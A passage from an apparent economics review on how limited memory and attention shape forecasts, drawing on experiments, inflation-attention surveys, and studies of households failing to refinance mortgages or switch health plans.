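
Here V is the variance of the courier's belief about the average before seeing today's pay, and the 1 is the variance of daily pay. Today's pay gets a larger weight g when the courier's memory is less reliable.

The courier then stores something for tomorrow and forgets the rest. Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues let their agent store anything, including a separate record of every day, and prove that storing a single number is best. In this example that number is the current estimate, so the best memory is a cached value, much like an entry in a Q-learning table.

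The cost of memory depends on the mutual information between the estimate and what the courier recalls of it the next day. Let k be the fidelity of memory, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect. The information is then −½ ln(1 − k), which becomes infinite as k approaches 1. On average the courier recalls $10 plus a share k of the gap between the estimate and $10, with some random noise. The pull towards $10 is sensible, because someone with a noisy memory should rely partly on what is true of such jobs in general. Overnight, the uncertainty changes to

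V tomorrow = (1 − k) × 1 + k × (uncertainty left today)

where the 1 is now the variance between jobs, and the uncertainty left after seeing today's pay is V/(V + 1).

### Why the weight on news stops falling

Suppose the courier can carry two bits, or 1.39 nats, from each day to the next. The courier does best by using all of this capacity, which makes k equal to 15/16. The table compares the weight g on each day's pay with the weight for a courier who remembers perfectly.

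| Day | Weight with perfect memory | Weight with two bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

With perfect memory, the courier's uncertainty shrinks towards zero, and a single day's pay eventually has almost no effect on the estimate. With two bits, the uncertainty at the start of each day settles at 0.25. Seeing the day's pay reduces it to 0.2, and forgetting overnight raises it back to 0.25. Each new day's pay therefore always gets a weight of 0.25/1.25, or 0.2.

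The courier gives too much weight to recent days, an error called recency bias, because the courier has stored and recalled older days more often. Today's pay has a weight of 0.2, yesterday's 0.15, and the day before's 0.11, with each day's weight three quarters of the next day's. After 100 days, a courier with perfect memory would give every day a weight of about 0.01, which is right because each day is equally informative about a fixed average.

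The estimate therefore keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation of 40 cents, however long the courier works. A little over half of this variance comes from chance in recent pay and the rest from noise in memory. Someone who knew the true average could predict the courier's mistakes, since the forecasts will usually be too high after a few good days. Two couriers with identical pay would also make different forecasts, because the noise in their memories would differ.

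In 1961 the economist John Muth objected to theories of biased forecasting, arguing that repeated experience should teach people to correct a systematic bias. That objection is weaker here because the courier's forecasts are already the best possible with such limited recall of past pay.

A courier with perfect memory would also give new pay a weight of 0.2 if they believed that the job's average pay drifted, with about 97% of its distance from $10 carrying over to the next day. These two explanations can be hard to tell apart using forecast data alone. The clearest difference is that people with perfect memory would make identical forecasts if they had the same beliefs and data, but in practice people's forecasts differ.

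In another version of the model, the agent has no fixed memory capacity but incurs a penalty for each nat it remembers. If average pay varies more between jobs than daily pay varies within a job, a small rise in this penalty can make the agent stop using memory altogether. When the variance between jobs is ten times the daily variance, a courier who stops using memory puts a weight of 0.91 on today's pay and starts the next morning with no memory of it.

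### An experiment with random series

*Overreaction in Expectations* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) tested how people forecast when the researchers know exactly how the data are generated. In the main version, 207 people recruited online each saw 40 past values of a random series, then forecast the next two values in each of 40 rounds. The series had an average of zero and a fixed persistence, the share of the latest value's distance from the average that is expected to remain in the next round. If the persistence is 0.6 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast of the next value is 30. More accurate forecasts earned more money, and the best possible forecasts would have earned about $5 on top of a $1.80 fee.

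Afrouzi and colleagues then measured how much people's forecasts moved for each one-point change in the latest value. For an ideal forecaster, this equals the persistence of the series.

| True persistence | Movement in people's forecasts | Movement if the estimated average moves by 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
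| 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

People overreacted at every level of persistence below 1, and most strongly when the latest value was useless for predicting the next one. This could happen because their estimate of the average moves with the latest value, as the last column shows. If ρ is the persistence, a sensible forecast is ρ times the latest value plus (1 − ρ) times the estimated average. If that estimate moves by 0.55 for each point in the latest value, the forecast moves by ρ + (1 − ρ) × 0.55 for each point. Using 0.55 at every level of persistence reproduces every result to within 0.1. This is a simplification, because in the memory model how much the estimate moves depends on persistence.

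Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues chose the memory capacity and prior uncertainty to fit the six figures for forecasts one round ahead. The fitted model also reproduces the strong overreaction in forecasts two, five and ten rounds ahead, which they had not used for fitting. This is good evidence that people misjudge the average, but weaker evidence about how good their memories are, because many combinations of capacity and prior uncertainty fit equally well. For the series with zero persistence, for instance, the observed 0.45 could come from a memory of 0.3 bits if the prior variance equals the variance of the series, or from a memory of 2.4 bits if the prior variance is ten times as large.

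The longer-horizon forecasts help rule out the explanation that people only overestimate persistence. Suppose the true persistence is 0.6 and people act as if it were 0.85. Their forecasts one round ahead then move 0.25 too much for each point in the latest value, but ten rounds ahead the excess is only 0.19, because 0.85¹⁰ is small. If the mistake is instead in their estimate of the average, an excess of 0.25 one round ahead grows to 0.62 ten rounds ahead. Afrouzi and colleagues found that overreaction was stronger at longer horizons.

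It is less clear that memory limited the participants, because they could see past values on the screen. Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues acknowledge that an agent who saw all the data at once, and could read it without effort, would forecast perfectly. Their model fits only if people mostly ignored the graph and relied on an impression they updated each round. That is plausible, since older experiments have found more recency bias when people revise an estimate after each piece of evidence than when they answer once at the end. But Afrouzi and colleagues describe the limit more broadly as the effort of using past information, which need not involve memory.

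Another experiment supports this general idea. One group saw a red line at zero, the true average. A second group had to click on the value from ten rounds earlier before making each forecast. Without these aids, people's next-round forecasts were too high by 0.22 for each point in the latest value. The red line reduced this to about 0.08 and clicking to about 0.07, although clicking had a less certain effect on forecasts two rounds ahead. The red line gives people the answer, so its effect is unsurprising. The effect of clicking is more interesting because clicking only drew attention to a number already on the screen.

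Statistical training did not help much. Afrouzi and colleagues told half of a group of 204 MIT computing and engineering students what kind of process generated the series, and those students made about the same errors as the others.

### Why average forecasts move too little

Professional forecasters seem at first to make the opposite mistake. Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko, in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015), compared revisions to the average forecast with the errors that remained. If forecasters used all the available news, the revisions would not predict the errors. But when the average forecast of US inflation rose by one point, inflation turned out about 1.2 points higher than the new forecast, so the average forecast had underreacted.

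Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, applied the test to individual forecasters as well as averages. Across 22 series of US forecasts of output, inflation, interest rates and other quantities, the average forecast underreacted in 17, but individuals overreacted in 14. For nominal GDP, a one-point rise in the average forecast was followed by an outcome 0.56 points above it, whereas a one-point rise in one person's forecast was followed by an outcome 0.22 points below it.

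Both results can hold if forecasters have different information. Suppose inflation is about to change by an unknown amount with a variance of 1. Each forecaster receives a private signal equal to the true change plus noise, which also has a variance of 1 and is independent across forecasters. The best response is to move the forecast by half the signal. Suppose everyone overreacts and moves it by 0.6 times the signal.

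If inflation rises by one point, the noise cancels out across forecasters and the average signal is 1. The average forecast rises by only 0.6, which is 0.4 too low. But a forecaster whose own signal is 1 should expect a rise of only 0.5, since part of a high signal is usually noise, so a forecast of 0.6 is 0.1 too high. For each point of revision, the average forecast is 0.67 too low, while individual forecasts are 0.17 too high. The average forecast should move more than any one forecaster has reason to, because the average signal is more accurate than any single forecaster's.

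Noise in people's information can thus explain why average forecasts underreact, and noisy memory can explain why individual forecasts overreact. According to Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues, Yeji Sung built a model in 2023 with both kinds of noise and found that it needs noisy memory to match the patterns in professional forecasts. Sung also found that leaving memory noise out seriously biases estimates of how noisy people's information is.

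The evidence on individuals is weaker than that on averages. If someone's forecast is mistakenly recorded as too high, the measured revision rises and the outcome looks lower relative to the forecast, which resembles overreaction. Bordalo and colleagues checked for this by using the revision at one horizon to predict the error at another, and still found overreaction. But individual forecasters underreacted when forecasting unemployment and short-term interest rates. Jeff Fuhrer studied professionals and households in the US and Europe and concluded that individuals generally underreact to new information. Fuhrer also found that they forget past information quickly, which fits a noisy memory better than the underreaction does.

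Timing may explain part of the disagreement. In *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020) found that after a shock to the whole economy, expectations move too little at first and overshoot later. They attribute this to forecasters having different information and extrapolating too far from it.

### When the present brings back similar memories

In the memory model, the courier stores an estimate before seeing the next day's pay, so the next day's pay can't affect what the courier recalls. Human memory often works differently because the current situation can bring similar past situations to mind, as Ma (2020) points out in *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts*, a discussion of an early draft of the model. A courier who has just had a bad day may remember other bad days and conclude that the job pays badly. The good days are still in memory, but nothing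 has prompted the courier to think of them.

Selective recall and imprecise memory both lead to overreaction, but they predict different mistakes after a run of bad days ends. If today's pay is ordinary, the courier with two bits of memory will still underestimate the job, because yesterday's bad pay has three quarters as much weight as today's. A courier who recalls similar days will think mainly of other ordinary days and stop underestimating the job at once. An unusual day from years ago could also affect the second courier's forecast if today resembles it, whereas the first courier's memory would no longer hold any information about it.

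Afrouzi and colleagues' explanation lies between these two. Their agent takes the latest value as its first guess of the average, then decides how much past information to retrieve to correct it. Retrieval takes effort, but stored information never decays, so every observation before the latest has equal weight. This fits their experiment well but doesn't explain why people in other settings give last month more weight than last year.

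Another theory, diagnostic expectations, assumes that people overestimate the probability of outcomes that news has just made more likely. Bordalo and colleagues use it to explain professional forecasts, and estimate that forecasters react about 50% more strongly to news than they should. In its standard form, though, the theory predicts no overreaction when the latest value contains no news about the future, the case in which people in the experiment overreacted most.

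Bianchi, Ilut and Saijo (2025) have since proposed a "smooth" version of diagnostic expectations in which people overreact more to weak signals and in long-range forecasts, and are overconfident, as they are in surveys. Overconfidence is a problem for the memory model, whose agent knows exactly how unreliable its memory is and is as uncertain as it should be. Experimenters are also starting to test explanations against each other. *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction* (Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo, 2025) compares three, including overconfidence in private signals and mistaken beliefs about persistence.

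### Valuations that wander

An agent with an efficient but imperfect memory can make bad choices even in a world that never changes. Suppose the courier chooses each day between two jobs that pay $10.50 and $10 on average, and can see what both paid the day before. If the courier keeps a separate two-bit memory for each job, the better job will look worse on about 24% of days. The courier will keep making this mistake indefinitely, losing about 12 cents a day on average. An observer might mistake the switching for a response to changing conditions or a taste for variety.

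Imperfect memory is useful when conditions change, because it protects against a mistaken belief that they are stable. Suppose the pay for a job falls permanently after 100 days and nobody tells the courier. A courier with two bits of memory makes 58% of the eventual adjustment in three days and 90% in eight. A courier with perfect memory who is sure that average pay never changes would take 101 days to adjust halfway.

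Forgetting also affects valuations that the agent isn't using. Unlike a Q-learning value, which stays the same while unused, an estimate in the memory model drifts back towards what is typical. If the courier has learned that a job averages $8 and stops doing it, the recalled estimate will on average be about $9 after 11 days. Outdated and correct valuations would both fade in this way, so the courier may return to a bad job after forgetting how bad it was.

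An AI agent that begins each session with only a short summary of earlier ones may have a similar problem, although a written summary needn't blur in this way. Telling an agent to think again helps if it is following a fixed rule despite having the relevant facts, but an agent that has lost the facts will only recompute its answer from the same poor summary. It would do better with a record of past results, and the clicking experiment suggests it may also need a prompt to check that record.

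## Do people and firms pay more attention when stakes and volatility rise?

If people choose what to pay attention to, they should pay more attention when mistakes become more harmful or conditions become more volatile. They would then hold outdated beliefs while a change is small and update them once it is large. Most of the evidence concerns inflation, which stayed low in rich countries for decades and then rose sharply in 2021 and 2022.

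Bracha and Tang (2022), in *Inflation Levels and (In)Attention*, use a formula for attention to inflation that has the same form as Gabaix's:

attention = 1 − c/(γσ²), or 0 if this is negative

Here c is the cost of attention, σ² is the variance of the person's beliefs before looking, and γ measures how much misjudging inflation hurts the person. If all three are 1, the person ignores inflation, but doubling the stakes γ raises attention to 0.5. Halving the cost c has the same effect, so we can't tell from a rise in attention alone which of the two changed.

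Attention is also hard to measure because nobody can observe it directly. People's uncertainty about future inflation is a poor guide, because in volatile times it can rise even if they are following inflation more closely. Disagreement between people is a poor guide too. If everyone starts with the same belief and sees inflation with independent noise, the variance of their estimates is m(1 − m)σ², where m is attention. This is zero when everyone ignores inflation and when everyone sees it perfectly, and largest when m = 1/2.

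### Telling people what they may already know

Weber, Candia and colleagues (2025) measured attention with randomized experiments in *Tell Me Something I Don't Already Know*. They asked people what inflation they expected over the next year, gave a randomly chosen group a published statistic, such as last year's inflation rate, and then asked everyone again. Someone who already knew the statistic should not change their answer, so a large change suggests that the person had not been paying attention.

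In 2018, for example, Weber and colleagues surveyed US households that regularly scan their purchases for the market research company Nielsen. Among households that received no figure, those whose first answer was one point higher gave a second answer that was 0.85 points higher on average. This slope was below 1 partly because the two questions were worded differently. Among households that received a figure, the slope was only about 0.2. The figure therefore removed about three quarters of the influence of people's earlier beliefs, and the researchers use this share to measure the response.

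| Group | Period | Inflation | Response to the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US households | 2018 | about 2% | about 75% |
| US households | late 2021 to early 2022 | about 7% | about 25% |
| Euro area households | late 2021 | about 5% | about 20% |
| Euro area households | late 2022 | about 9% | not clearly above 0% |
| US firms | 2019 | about 2% | 73% |
| US firms | 2023 | about 6% | 52% |
| New Zealand firms | 2014 to 2019 | below 2.5% | 35% to 95% |
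| Uruguayan firms | 2018 to 2023 | about 8% | about 0% |
| Italian firms | 2012 to 2021 | below 1% on average | 45% |
| Italian firms | late 2021 to early 2023 | above 5% | 4% |

When Weber and colleagues pooled all the experiments, they found that the response was about 6 percentage points smaller for each extra percentage point of inflation. The fitted response is about 60% when inflation is near 2% and falls to zero at about 11.5%.

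An older study, *Inflation Expectations, Learning, and Supermarket Prices* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2017), found the same contrast between Argentina, where inflation was above 20%, and the United States, where it was about 2%. But the two countries differ in many other ways. Repeating the experiment in one country as inflation rises removes most of these differences, so the results for US households and Italian firms are the most valuable in the table. The US surveys had 15,000 to 20,000 respondents each. The Italian survey has followed about 1,150 firms a quarter since 2012, and firms stay for years in either the group that receives the latest inflation figure or the group that doesn't.

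People might also repeat a figure back to please the researchers. Weber and colleagues checked this with the answers US households gave three months later, when they had little reason to repeat the number. Households' response to the figure was smaller at every date, as expected if people partly forget what they hear, but it still fell as inflation rose and was around zero when inflation was at its peak.

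The evidence is weaker elsewhere. Only about 300 US firms took part in each survey, and the fall from 73% to 52% could be due to chance. A version of the measure that doesn't adjust for the slope in the untreated group does show a clear fall. In Uruguay, the researchers could not get the second answer until the next month. Since the response fades over time in the United States, this delay could partly explain the zero response in Uruguay. In New Zealand, the lowest figure, 35%, comes from 2016, when inflation was close to zero. Weber and colleagues suggest that worries about falling prices may have put inflation in the news.

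People also report paying more attention to inflation when it is higher. In a January 2023 European Central Bank survey, over 60% of consumers said they were paying more attention to inflation than a year earlier, when it was lower, and only about 20% said they were paying little or none. Weber and colleagues split the respondents to a late 2022 experiment by how much attention they reported. Those who reported a lot did not respond to the figure, while the response among the rest was 19%. The difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

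Attention was uneven across topics. US households' response to information about last year's inflation rate fell much more than their response to information about the Federal Reserve's inflation target. They had learned that prices were rising fast but had learned less about the target.

### Searches, forecasts and "don't know"

Bracha and Tang measure inattention with the University of Michigan's survey of US consumers. When respondents say they expect prices to keep rising at the current rate, the interviewer asks what that rate is. The question doesn't test forecasting skill, so those who answer "don't know" evidently haven't been following inflation. These answers are less common when inflation is high, even after Bracha and Tang control for how uncertain people are. *Inflation Thresholds and Inattention*, an earlier version of this work, reported far fewer of them when inflation is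 above 4%.

In *Inflation and attention thresholds*, Korenok, Munro and Chen measured how often people in 37 countries searched for inflation on Google or mentioned it on Twitter. In most of the countries, this activity rose with inflation only after inflation passed a threshold, which they estimate at 3.55% for the United States. Banque de France's *Attention to inflation depends on its level* (2024) reports that mentions of inflation in newspapers and on social media also stayed flat until inflation passed a threshold.

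Pfäuti (2023), in *The Inflation Attention Threshold and Inflation Surges*, measured attention by how much people revise their inflation expectations after a forecast error. In the Michigan survey from 1978 to 2024, when inflation turned out one percentage point higher than US households expected, they raised their next forecast by an estimated 0.18 points if inflation was below about 4% and 0.35 points if it was above. Within each range, the response did not change with inflation.

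The attention formula doesn't quite predict this jump. In the formula, each person's attention rises smoothly from zero as the variance grows, and average attention should rise even more smoothly if people's attention costs differ. A jump in the average suggests that something reaches many households at about the same time, and news coverage is an obvious candidate.

Attention also affects inflation. Pfäuti found that news of a cut in oil supply raised US inflation more than twice as much when attention was high. By this estimate, the rise in attention in 2021 accounts for half of the supply-driven inflation that followed. A single household loses little by ignoring inflation and affects nobody else, but when millions start paying attention at once, they expect higher prices, and firms that expect higher prices raise their own.

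Business-cycle research finds that attention to the economy rises in recessions. In Flynn and Sastry's *Attention Cycles* (2023), US companies wrote more about economic conditions in their public documents during downturns, and they made smaller mistakes in choosing how many inputs, such as workers, to use. *Attention to the Macroeconomy* (Link, Peichl and colleagues, 2023) also finds more attention in bad times. Coibion and Gorodnichenko's 2015 work on forecast revisions finds that professional forecasters became less attentive during the Great Moderation, the unusually stable decades from the mid-1980s. These studies show the same pattern outside periods of high inflation.

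### Is attention worth more, or does it cost less?

People may respond less to a public figure for reasons other than already knowing it. Weber and colleagues considered three. People might have become more certain of their own forecasts, but their uncertainty stayed flat or rose slightly. They might have lost trust in official figures, but trust in the Federal Reserve's chair was about the same in 2023 as in 2014. Or they might have come to think that inflation lasts longer once it starts, which would make them follow current inflation more closely.

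People did come to see inflation as more persistent. In Weber and colleagues' model, this would make them respond less to news of last year's inflation but would not change their response to forecasts of next year's. Their response to forecasts also fell, so persistence can't be the whole explanation. The best remaining explanation is that more people already knew the figures.

They could have known them for either of two reasons. In the model, a household can work out inflation from the prices it happens to see, or it can pay a fixed cost to look up an official figure. It looks up the figure if this costs less than the equivalent effort of its own, which is

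(λ/2) × ln(1 + σ²/s²)

where σ² is the variance of inflation and s² is the noise in the official figure. Suppose λ and s² are both 1 and looking up the figure costs 0.5. If σ² is 1, the household's own effort would cost 0.35, so it doesn't look. If σ² rises to 9, its own effort would cost 1.15, so it does. But it would also look in calm times if the cost of finding the figure dropped from 0.5 to 0.3, perhaps because the figure was on the evening news.

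During the inflation surge, households searched more for inflation and inflation forecasts, and the media covered inflation more. Weber and colleagues say that they cannot separate the two. Bracha and Tang face the same problem, because the consumer attention they measure rises with news coverage, particularly when inflation is high. They add that some households learn that prices have risen without having to look for the information, because their money runs out before the end of the month. Running out of money also makes accurate knowledge more valuable to them.

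The two explanations have different implications for total attention. If inflation has become more volatile, the household has to take in more information to stay as certain as before. If official figures have only become easier to find, it can stop working out inflation from its shopping, and its total attention doesn't rise. If attention follows the stakes, people should also notice any change that matters enough to them, whereas if it follows the news, they may miss an equally important change that journalists ignore.

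Flynn and Sastry attribute firms' greater attention in recessions to higher stakes. A company's owners value an extra dollar of profit more when they are poorer, so managers have a stronger reason to avoid mistakes. Flynn and Sastry also find that mistakes shrink, which is useful evidence because a company could write more about a recession without thinking harder. But recessions are in the news too, so this evidence alone doesn't separate the two explanations either.

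Weber and colleagues also conclude that flat uncertainty during the surge fits an entropy cost of information, under which an attentive agent's remaining uncertainty doesn't depend on volatility. But Coibion and Gorodnichenko, who also worked on that study, write in *Inflation, Expectations and Monetary Policy* (2025) that uncertainty about future inflation increased during the surge. The support for entropy costs is therefore thin, and experiments that directly vary the stakes count against them.

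### Setting the stakes in a laboratory

An experimenter can raise the reward for a right answer without making the task harder, so any change in attention can be attributed to the reward. Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh did this in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (2023). Participants saw a screen of 100 red and blue balls and chose between options whose payoffs depended on how many were red. They could look for as long as they liked, so any limit on their accuracy came from the effort they were willing to make.

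In Dean and Neligh's experiments, participants were more accurate when they had more to gain, as rational inattention predicts. Dean and Neligh also found, as Matějka and McKay predicted, that adding an option can make an existing one more popular. Random tastes can't produce this result, so it is some of the best evidence that people adjust their attention to what is at stake.

The entropy cost fit the data less well. When there are two equally likely states, it predicts that the odds of a right answer grow exponentially with the reward. Someone who is right 73% of the time should be right 88% of the time when the reward doubles and 98% when it doubles again. Participants' accuracy improved more slowly. Economists who use the entropy cost to estimate the cost of attention when stakes are low will therefore probably overestimate attention when stakes are high.

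Participants also made more mistakes when the number of red balls was close to the point where the best option changed, which entropy costs don't predict because they treat close and distant comparisons as equally hard. The results fit better with a cost function that makes similar states harder to tell apart and allows a weaker response to incentives. People may therefore miss the early stages of a gradual change even if the stakes are high, because small changes are hard to detect.

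In *Discrete Adjustment to a Changing Environment* (2017), Mel Win Khaw, Luminita Stevens and Michael Woodford showed participants a long sequence of red and green rings drawn at random and had them keep a running estimate of the probability of one colour. The true probability occasionally changed without warning. Each new ring gave participants a reason to adjust their estimate slightly, and they could do so without penalty.

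Participants nevertheless left their estimates unchanged for many draws at a time and then moved them in jumps. There was no menu cost, although the estimates alone might suggest one. Participants did not follow a simple threshold rule either, since many of their adjustments were small and the same evidence did not always lead to the same response. They also preferred round numbers, even when choosing one took more effort. Shops' prices have the same features, including the small changes that menu-cost models struggle to explain.

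Khaw and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which limited attention affects both whether people adjust their estimate and what new estimate they choose. People in the model sometimes adjust when they needn't and sometimes fail to adjust when they should, but they are more likely to adjust when their error is large.

### After inflation fell

Consumers' attention to prices seems to depend on more than current inflation. In January 2023, almost half of euro area consumers said they were paying much or a great deal of attention to prices, according to *Geopolitical risk and scarring effects on consumer expectations* (Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues, 2026). By August 2025, inflation was close to the European Central Bank's 2% target, but the share had fallen only to 41%. In March 2026, a month after war broke out in Iran, it was back to almost 50%, even though inflation was still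 near the target.

The rebound is hard to reconcile with a fixed threshold at 4% inflation, but it fits the theory behind the threshold. In that theory, attention depends on how much a person expects inflation to vary, and someone who remembers what the war in Ukraine did to energy prices has good reason to expect another war to make inflation more variable. This is a kind of hysteresis, which Coibion and colleagues call a "scarring effect" of the earlier surge.

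News coverage of inflation followed a similar course. Aarab, Bańbura and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring attention to inflation in the news*, counted how many of over three million articles from France, Germany, Italy and Spain mentioned inflation. At the peak, the share was about five times its 1997 to 2011 average. By August 2025 it had fallen but was still above its level before the surge. Coverage of energy prices had mostly returned to normal, but coverage of food prices had not, and food inflation was still 3.2%. Some of the continued attention may therefore be a response to current conditions rather than a lasting effect of the surge.

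High attention did not give people accurate beliefs about inflation. Aarab and colleagues report that consumers' estimates of inflation rose quickly with actual inflation but fell more slowly. *Gone, But Not Forgotten* (Buelens, 2026) finds that euro area citizens remain highly attentive and still think inflation is well above the official figure. This may be because they are watching the level of prices, which never came back down, rather than how fast prices are rising. Someone who notices every week that butter costs far more than it did in 2020 will not learn from this that inflation is now 2%.

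*The Inflation Attention Threshold and Inflation Surges (Revised)* (Pfäuti, 2025) explains the slow end of the surge differently. Once inflation drops below the threshold, people pay less attention to it, so they correct their high expectations more slowly. If they correct 18% of the remaining error with each update, they have corrected 55% of the original error after four updates, compared with 82% at the high-attention rate of 35%.

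The European surveys suggest that people did not stop watching inflation, although Pfäuti's estimates are for the United States and measure how people revise forecasts, not how attentive they say they are. Weber and colleagues' method could help settle whether people stopped watching. If people again respond strongly to the official figure, they haven't been following it, whatever they say about their attention. But the experiments in the table end in 2023, before inflation had settled near the target.

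Coibion and Gorodnichenko worry that households and firms learn about the central bank mostly when it is missing its target. In this "cycle of selective inattention", people ignore inflation while it is low and start to follow it when it surges. US households did learn about the Federal Reserve's 2% target during the surge, but their long-run inflation expectations rose.

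## How much does inertia cost households?

Someone who ignores inflation loses a little on many small decisions, and the total is hard to add up. The cost of inertia is easier to measure in a few large decisions, such as choosing a mortgage or a health plan, because economists can compare what a household paid with what it could have paid.

A household with a fixed-rate mortgage pays the same interest rate for decades unless it refinances, replacing the loan with a new one at the current rate. Refinancing carries a fee, so the household should wait until the saving passes a threshold, much as a shop with a menu cost waits before changing a price.

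### Danish mortgages

Andersen, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Inaction in Household Finance*, followed 614,811 Danish households with fixed-rate mortgages between 2009 and 2017, when the market rate fell from almost 5% to below 2%. Denmark suits the study because almost nothing stops a household there from refinancing. Borrowers can refinance even if their home has lost value or their credit has worsened, as long as they don't borrow extra cash, and they can add the fee to the loan. In the United States, a bank can turn such borrowers down, so researchers often can't tell whether a household failed to act or had no choice. Danish registers also record the age, income, wealth and education of all borrowers, including those who never refinance.

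For each household, Andersen and colleagues calculated the threshold with a formula that accounts for the fee, the size of the loan, the chance of moving and the possibility that rates will fall further. On average, refinancing was worthwhile once it would cut the interest rate by 0.83 percentage points. Households were past their threshold in 44% of the quarters observed, but they refinanced in only 7.6% of those quarters. Four years after passing the threshold, about half still hadn't refinanced.

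If all households had refinanced at their thresholds, they would have saved an average of 0.98% of their mortgage each year, but they saved only 0.55%. The shortfall was about 2,700 kroner (roughly $400) a year, or 0.58% of household income. It was 1.18% of income for the poorest fifth of households and 0.86% for the least educated fifth.

### Waiting for a bigger gain, or not looking

The time and trouble of refinancing, which Andersen and colleagues call a psychological cost, could explain some of these delays, because it would make households hold out for a larger saving than the formula requires. It can't explain all of them if each household's cost stays the same. In that case, a household would never refinance for a smaller gain than one it had already passed up, but 35% of refinancing households did. Households that refinanced twice would also have acted at about the same gain both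 times, but the gains often differed widely.

Andersen and colleagues therefore added the possibility that a household doesn't consider refinancing at all in a given quarter. They call such a household "asleep". In simplified form, the chance that a household refinances in a quarter is

(1 − w) / (1 + exp(−b × (G − C)))

Here w is the probability that the household is asleep, and G is how far the available saving exceeds the threshold, in percentage points. C is the extra saving the household requires because of its psychological cost, and b measures how sharply an awake household responds to the gain.

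The two causes of delay appear differently in the data. A high C delays refinancing until the gain is large, after which the household acts reliably. A high w lowers the chance of refinancing at every gain, even very large ones. With values close to the study's averages (w of 0.87, C of 0.63 and b of 2.27), a household exactly at its threshold has a 2.5% chance of refinancing in a quarter. The chance is 6.5% at 0.63 points past the threshold, and it never exceeds 13%.

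The average psychological cost was 10,400 kroner (about $1,550), on top of an average fee of 5,850 kroner. When Andersen and colleagues left sleep out of the model, the estimated psychological cost rose to 457,602 kroner (about $69,000), nearly half the size of the average mortgage. That is implausibly high for the unpleasantness of paperwork. The estimate rose so much because, without sleep, a high psychological cost was the only explanation in the model for why so many households ignored large savings.

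Households delay refinancing for different reasons. Middle-aged and wealthy households had higher psychological costs, perhaps because their time is worth more. Older, poorer and less educated households were less likely to be considering refinancing at all, and they lost more as a share of their mortgages. Households that had just married or had a child were more ready to refinance, although new parents have little time to spare. Andersen and colleagues suggest that such events prompt people to reconsider their finances, which fits Ilut and Valchev's evidence that unfamiliar situations make people think again.

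The study didn't observe whether households were "asleep", because the registers don't record when anyone checked a mortgage rate. A household whose psychological cost of refinancing changed from quarter to quarter could look similar in the data. But the model fitted better when the share of sleeping households varied over time than when the psychological costs did, and that share fell in quarters when Danes searched Google more for refinancing.

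### American mortgages

*Failure to Refinance* (Keys, Pope and Pope, 2014) estimates how much US households lose by not refinancing their mortgages, after ruling out those that couldn't. Keys and colleagues started with about a million mortgages in December 2010, when the market rate was 4.3%. By simple arithmetic, 91% of the households could have saved money over the life of the loan by refinancing. After allowing for fees, taxes, the chance of moving and the option to wait, they found that refinancing at that point was worthwhile for only 41%. Among the 376,000 households with good credit at the start, no late payments and enough equity in their homes, the share was about 20%.

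The median household in that 20% was overpaying by $160 a month. Refinancing would have been worth about $11,500 to it, after discounting and allowing for taxes and moves. Rates kept falling and reached a record low in 2012, but 40% of these households were still in the same home with the same mortgage at the end of that year.

Some households that didn't refinance may have lost income or credit in ways the data didn't capture. Keys and colleagues checked this indirectly and found that 19% failed to refinance in the counties with the lowest unemployment and 20% in those with the highest.

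They also worked with a non-profit lender in Chicago that had already approved some of its borrowers for cheaper loans. In 2011 it wrote to 446 of them, offering a lower rate with nothing to pay up front, and 84% didn't respond. The median non-responder would have saved $17,700 in interest over the life of the loan.

After a later round of letters, the researchers reached 32 non-responders by phone. Up to a quarter hadn't opened the letter, so their beliefs about the available rate were probably out of date. Of those who had opened it, just over a third had meant to call the lender but never did, so knowing about the better rate was not enough to make them act. Another third thought the savings were too small to bother with. The survey is tiny, but it suggests that borrowers in the same group can be inactive for different reasons.

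### How economists infer a switching cost

Nobody observes a switching cost directly. Economists infer it by comparing people who have a default option with similar people who don't.

Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, estimated the cost of inertia at a large firm that changed its employees' health insurance. In one year the premium for the comprehensive plan rose. Employees who joined that year had no existing plan, and they rarely chose the comprehensive one. Those who had joined a year earlier were almost identical demographically, but many already had the comprehensive plan and would keep it unless they acted. Many more of them stayed in it than new employees chose it. From such differences, Handel estimated that inertia cost employees $2,032 a year on average.

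Suppose that 30% of new employees choose a generous plan, while 80% of existing employees who have it keep it. Suppose also that new employees' responses to price imply a logit model in which each extra $500 of value multiplies the odds of choosing a plan by e. The new employees' choices then imply that the generous plan is worth $424 less than its rival, while the existing employees' choices imply that it is worth $693 more. An economist would attribute the $1,117 difference to the cost of switching.

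But the same 80% would result if switching were free, 71% of existing employees never looked at their options, and the remaining 29% chose as new employees do. To tell the explanations apart, the economist needs to see how employees respond when the stakes change.

| Share in the generous plan | New employees | Existing employees, if switching costs $1,117 | Existing employees, if 71% never look |
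|---|---|---|---|
| At today's premium | 30% | 80% | 80% |
| After a further $1,000 rise | 5% | 35% | 73% |

Distrust would also distort the estimate. If people refuse a good offer because they suspect a trick, a model that leaves out distrust will count the savings they gave up as a cost of switching. Mistakes about the size of the savings have the same effect. Distrust is a less likely explanation for the Chicago borrowers, who already knew their lender.

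Sources differ on what Handel's $2,032 figure measures. LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), a summary of the research, gives it as the amount employees forgo each year, whereas later researchers cite it as the average switching cost. A switching cost is the largest loss someone would accept before changing plans, so a person with the average switching cost may lose much less than $2,032.

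### Drug plans chosen by lottery

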